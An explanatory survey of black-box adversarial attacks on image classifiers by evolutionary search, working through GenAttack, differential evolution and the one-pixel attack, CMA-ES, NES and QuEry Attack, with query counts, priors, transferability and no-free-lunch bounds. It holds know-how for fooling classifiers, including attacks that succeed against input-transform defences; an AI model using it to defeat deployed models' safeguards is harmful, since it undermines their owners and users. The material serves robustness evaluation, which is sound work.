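# Evolutionary search for black-box adversarial attacks, and how prior knowledge makes it easier

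## What is a black-box adversarial attack, and what counts as prior knowledge?

An adversarial attack is a search for an input that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong output, or a specific output the attacker chose in advance. The resulting input, called an adversarial example, is usually an ordinary input with a slight alteration. Spammers were using such attacks before deep learning, adding characters to their emails to get past filters (Yuan, He and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples*, 2017).

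In a black-box attack the attacker has only the model's answers, whereas in a white-box attack the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate from them which change to the input will do the most damage. Evolutionary algorithms suit the black-box setting because they need only a way to rank candidate inputs. They keep one or more candidates, vary them at random and retain the better ones. This can take a great many attempts, and much of the research is about what an attacker could know beforehand that would reduce that number.

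The standard illustration of an adversarial attack comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which added a faint pattern of noise to a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, had labelled the original correctly. The altered picture still looked like the same panda, but GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon. No value in the image changed by more than 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. This white-box attack computed the gradient, which gives for every pixel value the direction of change that raises the model's error, and moved each value by the same tiny amount in that direction.

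Goodfellow and colleagues argue that such small changes are enough because their effects add up. In a model that multiplies each of n input values by a weight and sums the results, shifting every value by ε in the harmful direction shifts the sum by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of the weights. The effect on the output therefore grows with n, so it is greater for larger images even though each value still changes by only ε.

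### The perturbation limit

Studies set a perturbation limit, ε, on the distance between the original input x and the altered input x′. Without a limit, an attacker could get the label "gibbon" by replacing the input with a photograph of a gibbon. Studies usually measure the distance with either the L∞ norm or the L2 norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, while the L2 norm is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

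Suppose an image has four values on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attacker changes them by +0.01, −0.03, 0 and +0.02. The L∞ distance is 0.03 and the L2 distance is √0.0014, about 0.037. If all four values change by 0.03 instead, the L∞ distance stays at 0.03 but the L2 distance becomes 0.06. An L∞ limit therefore lets the attacker change every value by the full limit, while an L2 limit makes the attacker choose between changing many values a little and a few values a lot.

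L2 distances look much bigger on real images. In *Guessing Smart*, Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018) attacked a classifier whose inputs have 268,203 values (299 by 299 pixels in three colours). They set an L2 limit of 25.89, which is the distance when every value changes by 0.05. Neither norm tracks human perception very well. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016), who also count altered pixels (L0), acknowledge that no such measure perfectly matches what people notice.

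### Queries, answers and goals

A query is one input sent to the target model, together with the model's answer. Researchers measure an attack's efficiency by the number of queries it uses. The model's owner may charge for queries or cap them, and a defender can watch for a long run of near-identical inputs.

Black-box attacks differ in how much the attacker learns from each of the model's answers. In a score-based attack, the model returns a probability for each possible output. In a label-only attack, which many papers call decision-based, it returns only the final output. If a small change to the panda image raises the probability of "gibbon" from 0.02 to 0.03, a score-based attacker can see the improvement and build on it, but a label-only attacker can't, because the model returns "panda" both before and after the change.

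Researchers disagree somewhat about which setting to focus on. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) concentrates on score-based attacks because they are generally stronger and harder to defend against. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) treats label-only access as the most practical assumption because deployed applications typically return only the label. But label-only attacks can need up to tens of thousands of queries, according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026).

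Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong output, so turning an Egyptian cat into a Persian cat counts as a success, while a targeted attack must produce one chosen output. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), a survey of 20 black-box attacks, collected figures that allow a fairly clean comparison of the two goals. They cover two score-based methods, TREMBA and P-RGF, run against the same kind of classifier (ResNet-34) under the same L∞ limit of 0.05. On average, TREMBA needed 27 queries for an untargeted success and 443 for a targeted one, and P-RGF needed 328 and 5,498. Both methods therefore needed about sixteen times as many queries for a targeted success, and both succeeded at least 98% of the time with either goal.

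The choice of target also matters. Carlini and Wagner report separate results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest. When there are only two possible outputs, these three cases are the same because there is only one wrong answer.

The threat model specifies what the attacker can see, how much they may change the input, how many queries they may make, and what counts as success.

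### The attack as an optimisation problem

Write f_k(x) for the score that the model gives to output k on input x, and t for the target. A targeted attack looks for an x′ such that

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f_t(x′) > f_k(x′) for every other output k,

within a budget of Q queries. In words, the attacker must find a change within the limit for which the model's top output is the target.

This condition is either met or not, but a search also needs a way to compare candidates that fail it. The usual measure is the margin, which is the highest score among the other outputs minus the target's score. If "panda" scores 0.70 and the target, "gibbon", scores 0.20, the margin is 0.50. A candidate that changes those scores to 0.60 and 0.28 has a margin of 0.32, so it is the better one to keep. The attack succeeds when the margin drops below zero. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) uses the untargeted version, in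 which the attacker tries to push the true label's score below the highest score among the other labels. An evolutionary search uses a number like this as its fitness, the value by which it ranks candidates.

The attacker can also hold the label fixed at t and minimize the distance ‖x′ − x‖, which is useful when the model returns only labels. The Boundary Attack, the label-only method that Brunner and colleagues build on, starts with an image that already belongs to the target class and moves it step by step towards the original. It keeps only images with the target label and succeeds when one is close enough to the original.

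### What makes the search hard

The number of queries an attack takes depends on the size of the search space, the share of that space that gives the wanted output, and how much information each answer provides.

Size is the easiest of these to quantify. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) consider an attacker who estimates the gradient in the most direct way, by changing one input value at a time and observing the score. For an image with 268,203 values, a single estimate at a single point takes 268,204 queries.

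A huge search space is an obstacle only if useful changes are rare within it. Ilyas and colleagues ran an experiment for another purpose that helps show how rare they are. They gave an untargeted attack the correct gradient sign for a random 20% of the input values, chose the remaining signs at random, and took one step of size 0.05. More than 60% of the images were misclassified. About 60% of the signs were correct in total, counting the 20% supplied and the half of the rest that were right by chance.

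Random guessing has almost no chance of getting 60% of the signs right. Coin flips over 268,203 values get 50% right on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, so 60% is roughly a hundred standard deviations away. A less accurate guess would surely fool the model on some images, and the calculation applies only to noise that treats every pixel independently. Still, it suggests why a little knowledge of the right direction can help more than any practical number of random trials.

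If the model returns only a label from a list of 1,000, each answer carries at most about ten bits of information, and usually far less, because nearly every answer repeats the one before it. Much of the search space is then a plateau, a region where all candidates have the same fitness, so selection cannot favor one over another.

### Surrogate models and transferability

An attacker without access to the target model can use a surrogate model, a different model that the attacker has full access to, as a stand-in. The attacker runs a white-box attack on the surrogate, whose gradients the attacker can compute, and sends the resulting adversarial example to the target. This often works because an adversarial example made for one model tends to fool others, including models with a different architecture or different training data. This property is called transferability.

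*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured how often over a hundred transfer methods succeed on the same 1,000 images, with an L∞ limit of 16/255, about 0.063. Untargeted examples made on a ResNet-50 network with MI-FGSM, a widely used gradient method, fooled ResNet-50 itself 99.9% of the time. They fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, 57.9% of the time, and a vision transformer, which has a quite different architecture, 14.5% of the time.

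Targeted examples transfer less well. The Self-Universality method produced the chosen label for every image on ResNet-50, but for only 6.2% of images on VGG-16 and 0.9% on the vision transformer. These rates depend heavily on the method, though. Targeted examples from L2T, which transforms the image in learned ways during the attack, succeeded 80.5% and 41.5% of the time on the same two models.

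Transfer attacks need hardly any queries when they work, but if one fails, the attacker has nothing to improve on. Brunner and colleagues describe them as efficient but unreliable for this reason. Much of the later work therefore uses the surrogate to guide a search that still queries the target.

### Three uses of prior knowledge

Prior knowledge is anything the attacker knows about the model, the data or the solution before the first query. The attacker can use it in a search in three ways.

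Seeding means starting from chosen candidates instead of random ones. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) generate candidate examples on local surrogate models and start the query-based search from them. Constraining means limiting the search space or the shape of the changes. Brunner and colleagues use smooth, low-frequency noise patterns instead of independent noise on each pixel, partly because many defences filter out fine-grained noise. Steering means biasing the direction of the next change. Brunner and colleagues also do this, mixing a portion of a surrogate's gradient into each random step so that the steps cluster around that gradient's direction.

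Brunner and colleagues describe both their noise patterns and their surrogate gradients as biases on one sampling procedure, and seeds, constraints and steering do overlap. Distinguishing them is useful mainly because they can fail in different ways. A bad seed wastes the queries needed to move away from it. A bad constraint may exclude every solution, and then no number of queries will help. Bad steering mostly slows the search, provided that each step keeps some randomness.

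What should count as *prior* is less obvious. Ilyas and colleagues use the term for two things. One is that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, which anyone can know before querying the target. The other is the gradient estimate from the previous step, which closely resembles the next gradient (a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction). The similarity between successive gradients is prior knowledge in the sense used here, but the attacker has to query the target to get the estimate. Surrogates can also depend on queries. In an early transfer attack that Mahmood and Rathbun describe, the attacker trained the surrogate on labels obtained by querying the target, and those queries should be counted as part of the attack.

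Ilyas and colleagues show theoretically that Natural Evolution Strategies, an evolutionary method that estimates a good direction from many random trials, comes close to the best possible gradient estimate when nothing is known about the gradient. For attacks that work by estimating gradients, a large further saving in queries therefore has to come from knowing something about the gradient. When they added both of their priors to an untargeted attack, the average number of queries fell from 1,735 to 703 on the images that the attack could solve without them, and the share of images left unsolved after 10,000 queries fell from 22.2% to 4.6%.

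### Why defenders run these attacks

Evaluators run black-box attacks partly because they match the access an outsider has to a deployed model. Another reason is that some defences make a model's gradients uninformative without making the model much safer, an effect called gradient masking. Yuan and colleagues cite a case in which models trained on adversarial examples resisted white-box attacks better than black-box ones for this reason, so a white-box test alone would have overstated their robustness.

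These success rates can be hard to compare because papers count success differently. Mahmood and Rathbun compare two score-based attacks on the same classifier, with reported success rates of 92.2% for the Square attack and close to 100% for ZO-ADMM. The Square figure includes only adversarial examples within an L2 distance of 5 from the original image, while the ZO-ADMM figure includes any misclassified image, however far it is from the original.

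Failures are even harder to interpret. Defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first, once cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then wrote stronger attacks that found adversarial examples for 100% of the images they tried, which showed that the earlier attacks had been too weak. Theirs were white-box attacks, with full access to the model. A black-box search has less information, and *Contract And Conquer* (2026) notes that known black-box methods generally do not guarantee success. So while one adversarial example within the limit proves that a model is vulnerable at that input, a failed search shows only that this search, with this budget and this much prior knowledge, did not find one.

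## How does an evolutionary algorithm find an adversarial input?

An evolutionary attack repeats a cycle of querying the model, selecting candidates and varying them until one produces the output the attacker wants or the query budget runs out. Published attacks differ mainly in what they keep from each round and how they vary it.

*GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) attacks image classifiers with a textbook genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates and makes new ones by combining two parents. The attack is targeted and score-based, and it keeps its changes to the image within an L∞ limit.

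### GenAttack step by step

The search starts with N copies of the original image. GenAttack adds a random number between −ε and ε to every value of every copy, so the candidates differ from one another but all lie within the limit.

It then queries the model with each candidate and computes a fitness from the returned probabilities:

F(x) = log f_t(x) − log Σ f_k(x),

where the sum runs over every label k except the target t. Because the probabilities add up to 1, that sum is just 1 − f_t(x), and the fitness is the logarithm of the target's odds.

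Alzantot and colleagues preferred this measure to the raw target probability partly because it also rewards lowering the probabilities of the other labels. But lowering their sum is the same as raising the target's probability, so both measures rank the candidates in the same order. The logarithm changes how far apart the candidates' scores are. Early in a targeted attack, one candidate might give the target a probability of 0.0001 and another 0.0003. The raw difference is negligible, but the difference in fitness is about 1.1.

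That distance matters because GenAttack chooses parents with a softmax, which turns fitness values into probabilities. Candidate i becomes a parent with probability

exp(F_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(F_j/τ).

The temperature τ controls how strongly selection favours the fitter candidates. When τ is very low, the best candidate nearly always becomes the parent, and when τ is very high, all candidates have about the same chance of becoming the parent.

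The best candidate also passes into the next generation unchanged, which is called elitism. The best fitness in the population therefore never falls, as long as the model always gives the same output for the same input.

Children fill the other N − 1 places. To make each child, GenAttack draws two parents and copies each image value from one or the other at random, a step called crossover. Mutation then changes each of the child's values with probability ρ, adding a random number between −αε and αε. In the experiments on small images, ρ was 0.05 and α was 1, so mutation changed about one value in twenty, by up to the full limit ε. Finally, GenAttack clips the child, moving any value more than ε from the original back to the edge of the limit.

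### One generation with three candidates

Suppose the original image shows a panda, the target is "gibbon", and the population has three candidates, A, B and C. The probabilities below are invented.

| Candidate | Probability of "gibbon" | Fitness | Chance of selection at τ = 1 | Chance of selection at τ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | −3.89 | 11% | 0.3% |
| B | 0.05 | −2.94 | 29% | 8% |
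| C | 0.10 | −2.20 | 60% | 92% |

The released code, UCLA Networked & Embedded Systems Laboratory's *GenAttack* (2018), uses the lower temperature by default. If the softmax took the raw probabilities instead of the fitness values, the three chances at τ = 1 would be 32%, 33% and 35%, and selection would have almost no effect.

C has the highest fitness, so GenAttack keeps it unchanged and creates two children. Suppose it draws C and B as the parents of one child. One pixel value is 0.50 in the original image, 0.53 in C and 0.46 in B, and it can change by at most 0.05 from the original. By chance, the child copies 0.53 from C and mutation selects this value, adding 0.04 to make 0.57. Clipping then reduces it to 0.55. The same process applies independently to every other value in the image.

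For the other child, GenAttack may well draw C twice. Crossover then does nothing, and the child is a mutated copy of C.

The attack now queries the model with the two children. If the model assigns them "gibbon" probabilities of 0.13 and 0.07, the child with 0.13 becomes the new best candidate. If both score below C's 0.10, C remains the best candidate and the attack tries again from C. Either way, the generation takes two queries instead of three, because the attack already has C's score.

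### A formula that favours the worse parent

When two parents differ in fitness, the child should presumably inherit more from the better one. Alzantot and colleagues give the probability of copying a value from parent 1 as

p = F_1 / (F_1 + F_2).

This works if fitness values are positive, but here they are negative, so the child takes more of its values from the less fit parent. With C as parent 1 and B as parent 2, p = −2.20 / (−2.20 − 2.94) = 0.43, so C supplies only 43% of the child's values, although it is fitter than B. If A, which is even less fit, replaces B, C's share drops to 36%.

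A candidate's fitness is positive only if the target's probability is above 0.5, and by then the target is the model's top label and the attack has succeeded. The formula as printed would therefore favour the worse parent at every crossover between unequal parents, in every run.

The released code instead divides parent 1's selection probability by the sum of the two parents' selection probabilities. At τ = 1, C then supplies 68% of the values when the other parent is B and 84% when it is A. So if the published results came from this code, the mistake is probably only in the printed formula, not in the experiments.

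The code also differs from the paper in smaller ways. Its starting noise changes only a random subset of the values. It clips the image just before each query but doesn't clip the stored noise, so stored values can exceed the limit even though the images sent to the model never do.

### The comparison with ZOO

When GenAttack appeared, the attack to beat was ZOO, short for zeroth order optimization, which estimates the model's gradient one input value at a time. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, raise a single value slightly, lower it slightly, and compare the model's loss in the two cases:

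g_i ≈ [L(x + h·e_i) − L(x − h·e_i)] / 2h.

Here L is a loss that falls as the attack gets closer to success, e_i is a change to value i alone, and h is 0.0001. Each value takes two queries, so one full gradient for a 299 by 299 colour image takes 536,406 queries. To use fewer queries per step, Chen and colleagues estimate and update a random batch of 128 values at a time.

Alzantot and colleagues ran GenAttack and ZOO on the same two classifiers, one for the handwritten digits of MNIST and one for the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, which fall into ten classes. For each dataset they took 1,000 test images that the model classified correctly and gave each a random target. On MNIST, GenAttack succeeded on every image with a median of 996 queries, while ZOO succeeded on 98% with a median of 2,118,222. On CIFAR-10, GenAttack succeeded on 96.5% of images with a median of 804 queries, while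 ZOO succeeded on 93.3% with a median of 2,064,798.

An MNIST image has 784 values, so ZOO would need 1,568 queries to estimate one full gradient. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so it would need 6,144. On both datasets, GenAttack's median attack finished in fewer queries than ZOO would need for that one estimate.

The ratio of more than 2,000 isn't a fair measure of evolution's advantage over gradients. ZOO has a harder task, because it has to minimize the L2 distance from the original image as well as change the label, whereas GenAttack can stop at any successful image within its limit. Alzantot and colleagues made the comparison fairer by setting the limits (0.30 for MNIST and 0.05 for CIFAR-10) to match the average L∞ distance of ZOO's successful images, but the difference in goals remains. ZOO also uses unusually many queries to estimate a gradient. On the larger images of ImageNet,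 GenAttack's median query count was only 25% lower than that of a more efficient gradient estimator, even with the help of a reduced search space.

The medians also cover only successful attacks. With success rates this high, that makes little difference. If failures counted as very long runs, GenAttack's CIFAR-10 median would move from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile of the successful runs. An average would change much more. GenAttack failed on 35 of the 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a cap of 100,000 queries, and including those failures would add 3,500 to the average number of queries per image. For an attack with a low success rate, even the median is misleading, because it describes only the images that were easiest to attack.

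### Why a small population worked best

GenAttack used a population of six in these experiments. Alzantot and colleagues judged this a reasonable balance after running the attack on 20 images with populations of different sizes. Larger populations needed fewer generations because they tried more variations in each, but every extra candidate added one query per generation.

A rough calculation shows why the best population size is so small. If the effects of random mutations on fitness follow a bell curve, the best of five mutants is about 1.2 standard deviations better than the average one, and the best of 100 is about 2.5 standard deviations better. The larger group needs twenty times as many queries for about twice the gain. Using the same queries for twenty rounds of five is usually better, because each round starts from the best result of the one before. With six candidates and five new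 queries per generation, 804 queries are enough for about 160 generations, compared with eight generations for 100 candidates.

In a very small population, the candidates soon become near-copies of the best one, and crossover between them produces nothing new. The exact population size probably isn't important. Twenty images is a small sample, and the released code's instructions use four candidates for MNIST and CIFAR-10. An attacker who cares more about time than queries might prefer a larger population, because the model can process a whole generation as one batch.

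### Differential evolution and the one-pixel attack

Differential evolution also keeps a population, but it takes the size and direction of its changes from the population itself. In its basic form it picks three candidates a, b and c at random and makes a new one,

v = a + F·(b − c),

where F is a fixed factor such as 0.5 (and not the fitness). The new candidate then competes with one particular member of the old population and replaces it only if it is fitter. While the candidates are spread out, the differences between them are large and the search takes large steps. As they gather around a good solution the steps shrink, so nobody has to set a schedule for them.

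Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, used differential evolution to find attacks that change only one pixel, by any amount. Each candidate is so a list of five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour. The attack starts with 400 such lists, according to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018).

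An 8-bit image of 32 by 32 pixels allows about 17 billion different one-pixel changes, far too many to try one by one. Differential evolution suits the problem because the pixel's position matters as much as its colour. A gradient measures how the output responds to small colour changes at each pixel, but it is a poor guide to the large change that a one-pixel attack needs.

Su and colleagues found a one-pixel change that produced at least one target class for 68.36% of the test images from Kaggle's version of CIFAR-10 and for 16.04% of ImageNet images. An image counted if any wrong label could be reached, so these rates don't measure how often an attacker could get a particular label. The model's confidence in the wrong label averaged 73.22% on CIFAR-10 and 22.91% on ImageNet. ImageNet's probability is split among a thousand labels, so a low score can still be the highest.

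Success rates also depend on what counts as a success. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) keeps the same search settings but counts a success only if the network classified the image correctly beforehand, since an image it already gets wrong needs no attack.

The search takes many queries for only five numbers. Each generation of 400 candidates takes 400 queries, so the first generation and the ten after it take 4,400 in total.

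### The (1+1) evolution strategy

The simplest evolutionary algorithm keeps a single candidate. In each round it makes one mutated copy, queries the model with it, and keeps the better of the two. It is called (1+1) because one parent competes with one child.

The main setting is the size of the mutation. Very small mutations improve the fitness about half the time, but only slightly, while very large ones almost never improve it. A classic rule aims for about one mutation in five to succeed. The algorithm makes mutations larger when more than a fifth succeed and smaller when fewer do.

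This strategy wastes few queries, since every query tests a change to the best image so far. But if no single step from the current candidate leads to a better one, the search gets stuck, whereas a population may still contain another candidate that can be improved. In practice the simple strategy does very well. The Square attack, which changes one square patch of the image at a time, has the same structure.

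### CMA-ES learns the shape of its mutations

GenAttack and the basic (1+1) strategy mutate each input value independently, which is inefficient if some values need to change together. For example, raising two neighbouring pixels at once might increase the target's probability, while raising one and lowering the other reduces it. Independent mutations produce both combinations equally often, however long the search runs.

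CMA-ES, or covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, learns such relationships during the search. Instead of a list of candidates, it keeps a description of where good candidates are likely to be. The description consists of a centre m, an overall step size σ and a covariance matrix C, which records how much each value varies and which values tend to vary together. In each generation it samples new candidates

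x_i = m + σ·y_i, with y_i drawn from a normal distribution with covariance C.

It ranks them, moves m to a weighted average of the best ones, and then adjusts the matrix towards the steps that worked:

C ← (1 − c)·C + c·Σ w_i·y_i·y_iᵀ.

The sum covers only the best candidates. The weights w_i add up to 1, with the largest going to the fittest candidate, and c is a small learning rate. The full method has another term, which tracks the direction in which the centre has moved over several generations. In the two-pixel example, the successful steps mostly have the same sign for both pixels, so the product of the two entries is usually positive. Adding these products to C makes later steps tend to move the two pixels together, so the candidates spread out more along the useful direction and less across it.

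CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the candidates by fitness, so it would behave the same with GenAttack's logarithm as with the raw target probability.

CMA-ES is hard to use on whole images because its covariance matrix is so large. For n input values, the matrix has n(n + 1)/2 distinct entries, which is about 4.7 million for a CIFAR-10 image and 36 billion for an image of 268,203 values. Learning that many entries reliably takes far more queries than an attacker can make. Attackers therefore use CMA-ES when a few numbers can describe the whole change, or they restrict the matrix, for instance to its diagonal, as some label-only attacks do. *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances* (Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper, 2022) mentions an attack of the first kind, which uses CMA-ES and differential evolution to draw a visible scratch on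 the image.

### Natural evolution strategies estimate a gradient

Natural evolution strategies (NES) also keep a distribution of candidates, but in the form used for attacks, only its centre moves. Ilyas and colleagues applied the method to image classifiers in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018). The attack samples noisy images around x to estimate how the average loss over the distribution would change if its centre moved.

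*Output Randomization* (2021) gives the estimate and the update in a compact form. The attack draws m random noise patterns u_1 to u_m from a standard normal distribution, and queries the model with each pattern added to the image and with each pattern subtracted:

g = 1/(2mσ) · Σ [L(x + σu_i) − L(x − σu_i)]·u_i,

x ← x − η·sign(g).

Here σ sets the width of the cloud, η sets the size of the step, and L is the loss that the attacker wants to reduce. After each step, the attack clips the image back to within the limit. The 2018 version adds momentum, so each step keeps part of the direction of the previous ones.

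Suppose that adding one noise pattern gives a loss of 2.30 and subtracting it gives 2.10. The pattern contributes to g in proportion to the difference, 0.20, and the update moves the image in the opposite direction, towards the lower loss. If the two losses were equal, the pattern would contribute nothing to g.

Over a small enough region, the loss is practically linear, so the difference between the two losses is 2σ times the dot product of u_i and the true gradient. Each pattern is therefore weighted by how well it lines up with the gradient. Averaging many of these weighted patterns largely cancels the components perpendicular to the gradient, so the result approximates the gradient.

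With few patterns they cancel only partly. For m pairs and n input values, the cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient is about √(m/(m + n)). With 50 pairs, or 100 queries, on an image of 268,203 values, the similarity is about 0.014, so the estimate is almost at right angles to the gradient. That is still several times the similarity of a single random pattern, which is typically about 0.002 in size and as likely to be negative as positive. The NES estimate's similarity is nearly always positive, and the errors of successive steps partly cancel out.

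Whether NES counts as an evolutionary algorithm is partly a matter of taste, because it samples random variations and uses their fitness but doesn't retain the better ones. Alzantot and colleagues class it with the gradient estimators, as a version of ZOO's method that uses random directions instead of single pixels. The practical difference is that when a change lowers fitness, NES moves the opposite way, while GenAttack only becomes less likely to choose that candidate as a parent.

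### Does avoiding gradients help against defences?

Alzantot and colleagues argue that a search without gradients has an advantage when a defence hides them. They tested GenAttack on CIFAR-10 classifiers that transform each image before classifying it:

- Against a defence that removes three bits of colour depth, GenAttack succeeded on 93% of images with a median of 2,796 queries.
- Against JPEG compression it succeeded on 88% with a median of 3,541.
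- Against total variance minimization, which drops half the pixels at random and reconstructs the image from the rest, it succeeded on 70%. The model's answers to this defence vary from one query to the next, so GenAttack averaged 32 queries for every fitness value, and the median cost was 5,888 times 32, or about 188,000 queries.

The last two tests allowed changes of up to 0.15, three times the limit in the main CIFAR-10 experiment, so their success rates aren't comparable with the 96.5% on the undefended model.

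ZOO almost completely failed against colour-depth reduction and JPEG compression on ImageNet. The small size of its test changes may explain this more than its reliance on gradients does. If an 8-bit image loses three bits, each colour has 32 levels left, spaced about 0.03 apart. ZOO shifts a value by 0.0001 in each direction, and in more than 99% of cases both versions round to the same level. The model then returns the same scores twice, and the estimated gradient is zero. The defence has created a plateau, and GenAttack's mutations of up to 0.05 are large enough to cross it. An NES attack with a wide enough cloud might cross it too, so ZOO's failure doesn't show that all gradient estimates are useless here.

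### What later attacks changed

In the years after GenAttack, much of the work on genetic attacks aimed to improve the starting population and mutations and to make perturbations smaller. *POBA-GA* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2019) starts from noise patterns that differ in variance and in the number and size of their noise points, to make the first population more diverse. It also describes seeding the starting population with the results of white-box attacks. Its fitness function rewards a candidate for misleading the model and penalizes it for the size of its perturbation, whereas GenAttack treats all images within the perturbation limit as equally acceptable.

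Lapid and colleagues changed more in their QuEry Attack, which is untargeted and keeps 70 candidates. The starting noise consists of vertical stripes one pixel wide, with each colour channel of a stripe shifted up or down by the full limit. A mutation shifts a whole square of pixels together. The square covers 10% of the image at first and shrinks during the search. To select a parent, the algorithm takes the best of 25 randomly picked candidates instead of using a softmax, so only the candidates' ranking matters.

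QuEry Attack minimizes a fitness equal to the true label's score minus the highest score among the other labels, plus the L2 distance from the original image. Lapid and colleagues added the distance to favour images closer to the original, because most of their successful images lay at the very edge of the limit.

Both the stripes and the squares come from the Square attack. They reflect prior knowledge that convolutional networks are especially sensitive to such patterns. At a limit of 24/255 (about 0.094), QuEry Attack needed a median of one query on ImageNet for each of three classifiers. For at least half the images, therefore, the first striped picture fooled the model and no evolution took place.

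Under stricter limits, the attacks have to search for an adversarial input. The medians below come from 200 ImageNet images per classifier, and both attacks succeeded on at least 95% of the images in every case.

| Classifier | Limit | QuEry Attack, median queries | Square attack, median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 12/255 | 22 | 32 |
| Inception-v3 | 6/255 | 276 | 263 |
| ResNet-50 | 12/255 | 13 | 26 |
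| ResNet-50 | 6/255 | 211 | 248 |
| VGG-16-BN | 12/255 | 1 | 5 |
| VGG-16-BN | 6/255 | 77 | 86 |

At the strictest limit, QuEry Attack and the Square attack perform similarly, with the Square attack slightly ahead on Inception-v3, although Lapid and colleagues conclude that QuEry Attack is superior. On a CIFAR-10 version of ResNet-50 at 6/255, QuEry Attack succeeded on more images (99% against 87%) but needed more queries (a median of 565 against 449). The Square attack uses the same stripes and squares but keeps only one candidate and has no crossover. If it does about as well, most of the efficiency probably comes from those patterns and not from the population.

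The more recent *GenGradAttack* combines a genetic algorithm with gradient-based fine-tuning to try to speed up the search, but unlike GenAttack, it needs gradients.

ZOO's two million queries were already out of date as a baseline in 2018, when several attacks reduced the median number of queries for a targeted attack on ImageNet to between 10,000 and 15,000. QuEry Attack's medians date from 2022. Because that attack is still available, its medians are only upper bounds on the queries an untargeted, score-based attack needs in 2026 against the same undefended classifiers and under the same limits. They don't apply to label-only attacks, which can need far more queries.

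## What makes the search hard when nothing is known in advance?

QuEry Attack fooled Inception-v3 with a median of 276 queries, even though an image has 268,203 values that could each change by up to 6/255. An attacker who knew nothing about the problem would need far more queries. Mathematicians have worked out how many more for some simple artificial problems that resemble real attacks in some ways.

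### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. A problem here is a function f that gives every candidate a fitness. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, write the theorem for two methods a and b as

Σ_f δ(k, c(Y(f, m, a))) = Σ_f δ(k, c(Y(f, m, b))).

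Y(f, m, a) is the list of fitness values that method a obtains in its first m queries on f, and c turns that list into one performance score, such as the best value found. The symbol δ is 1 if that score equals k and 0 otherwise. Each side of the equation therefore counts the functions on which a method scores k, and the two counts are equal for every k.

The theorem assumes finitely many candidates and fitness values, which is always true on a digital computer. It gives every function equal weight, and it counts only queries to candidates the method hasn't tried before.

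A small example shows why. With four candidates and a fitness of either 0 or 1, there are 16 possible functions. Suppose the first query returns 1. Eight functions agree with that answer, and for each untested candidate, four of those eight give a 1. The answer therefore doesn't help choose the next query, and neither does any later answer.

A method that beats random search on some functions must lose to it by the same total amount on the others. Wolpert (2020) points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that even a method that always climbs towards higher fitness does no better, averaged over all possible functions, than one that always descends.

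### Why real models can still be easy to attack

Most of the functions in that average are noise, in which the scores of two neighbouring images are unrelated. A real classifier's scores usually change very little when one pixel of a photograph becomes slightly brighter. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) calls this a fundamental objection to applying the theorem, since many of these functions would never arise in a real problem.

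Igel and Toussaint show that all methods perform equally on a smaller set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling any function's fitness values among the candidates always gives another function in the set. Classifiers almost certainly fail this condition, because a shuffled classifier could give "panda" a probability of 0.99 for one image and 0.01 for an image that differs by one step in one pixel. Igel and Toussaint also show that a set can't be closed under permutation if all its functions are too smooth to jump across the whole range of fitness between neighbours. Closed sets are also rare. With four candidates and two fitness values, only 31 of the 65,535 non-empty sets of functions are closed.

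When the condition fails, some methods can be better than others, but the theorem doesn't show which ones. Wolpert and Macready stress that structure in a problem justifies a particular method only if the designer knows the structure and builds it into the method. For example, GenAttack's small mutations make sense only if images close to a good candidate tend to be good too. In that sense, even a search that starts from random noise uses some prior knowledge.

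The theorem also doesn't imply that search is slow. If M of the N candidates are solutions, Igel and Toussaint give the average number of queries, over all functions with M solutions, as

(N + 1)/(M + 1).

If a search never tests the same candidate twice, it needs about 500,000 queries on average to find the only solution among a million candidates, but only about 999 to find one if there are 1,000 solutions. A problem without any structure is therefore still fairly easy if enough of its candidates are solutions.

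### The counting bound

Another limit comes from how many different answers the model can give. Suppose that exactly one of N candidates is the solution and that each query has at most r possible answers. After q queries, the attacker has seen one of at most r^q sequences of answers. If r^q is less than N, at least two candidates would produce the same sequence, so the attacker can't tell which of them is the solution. To tell all N candidates apart, the attacker needs

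q ≥ log N / log r.

Doerr (2018), in *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics*, gives a lower bound of ⌈log_r N⌉ − 1 on the average number of queries that the best possible method needs.

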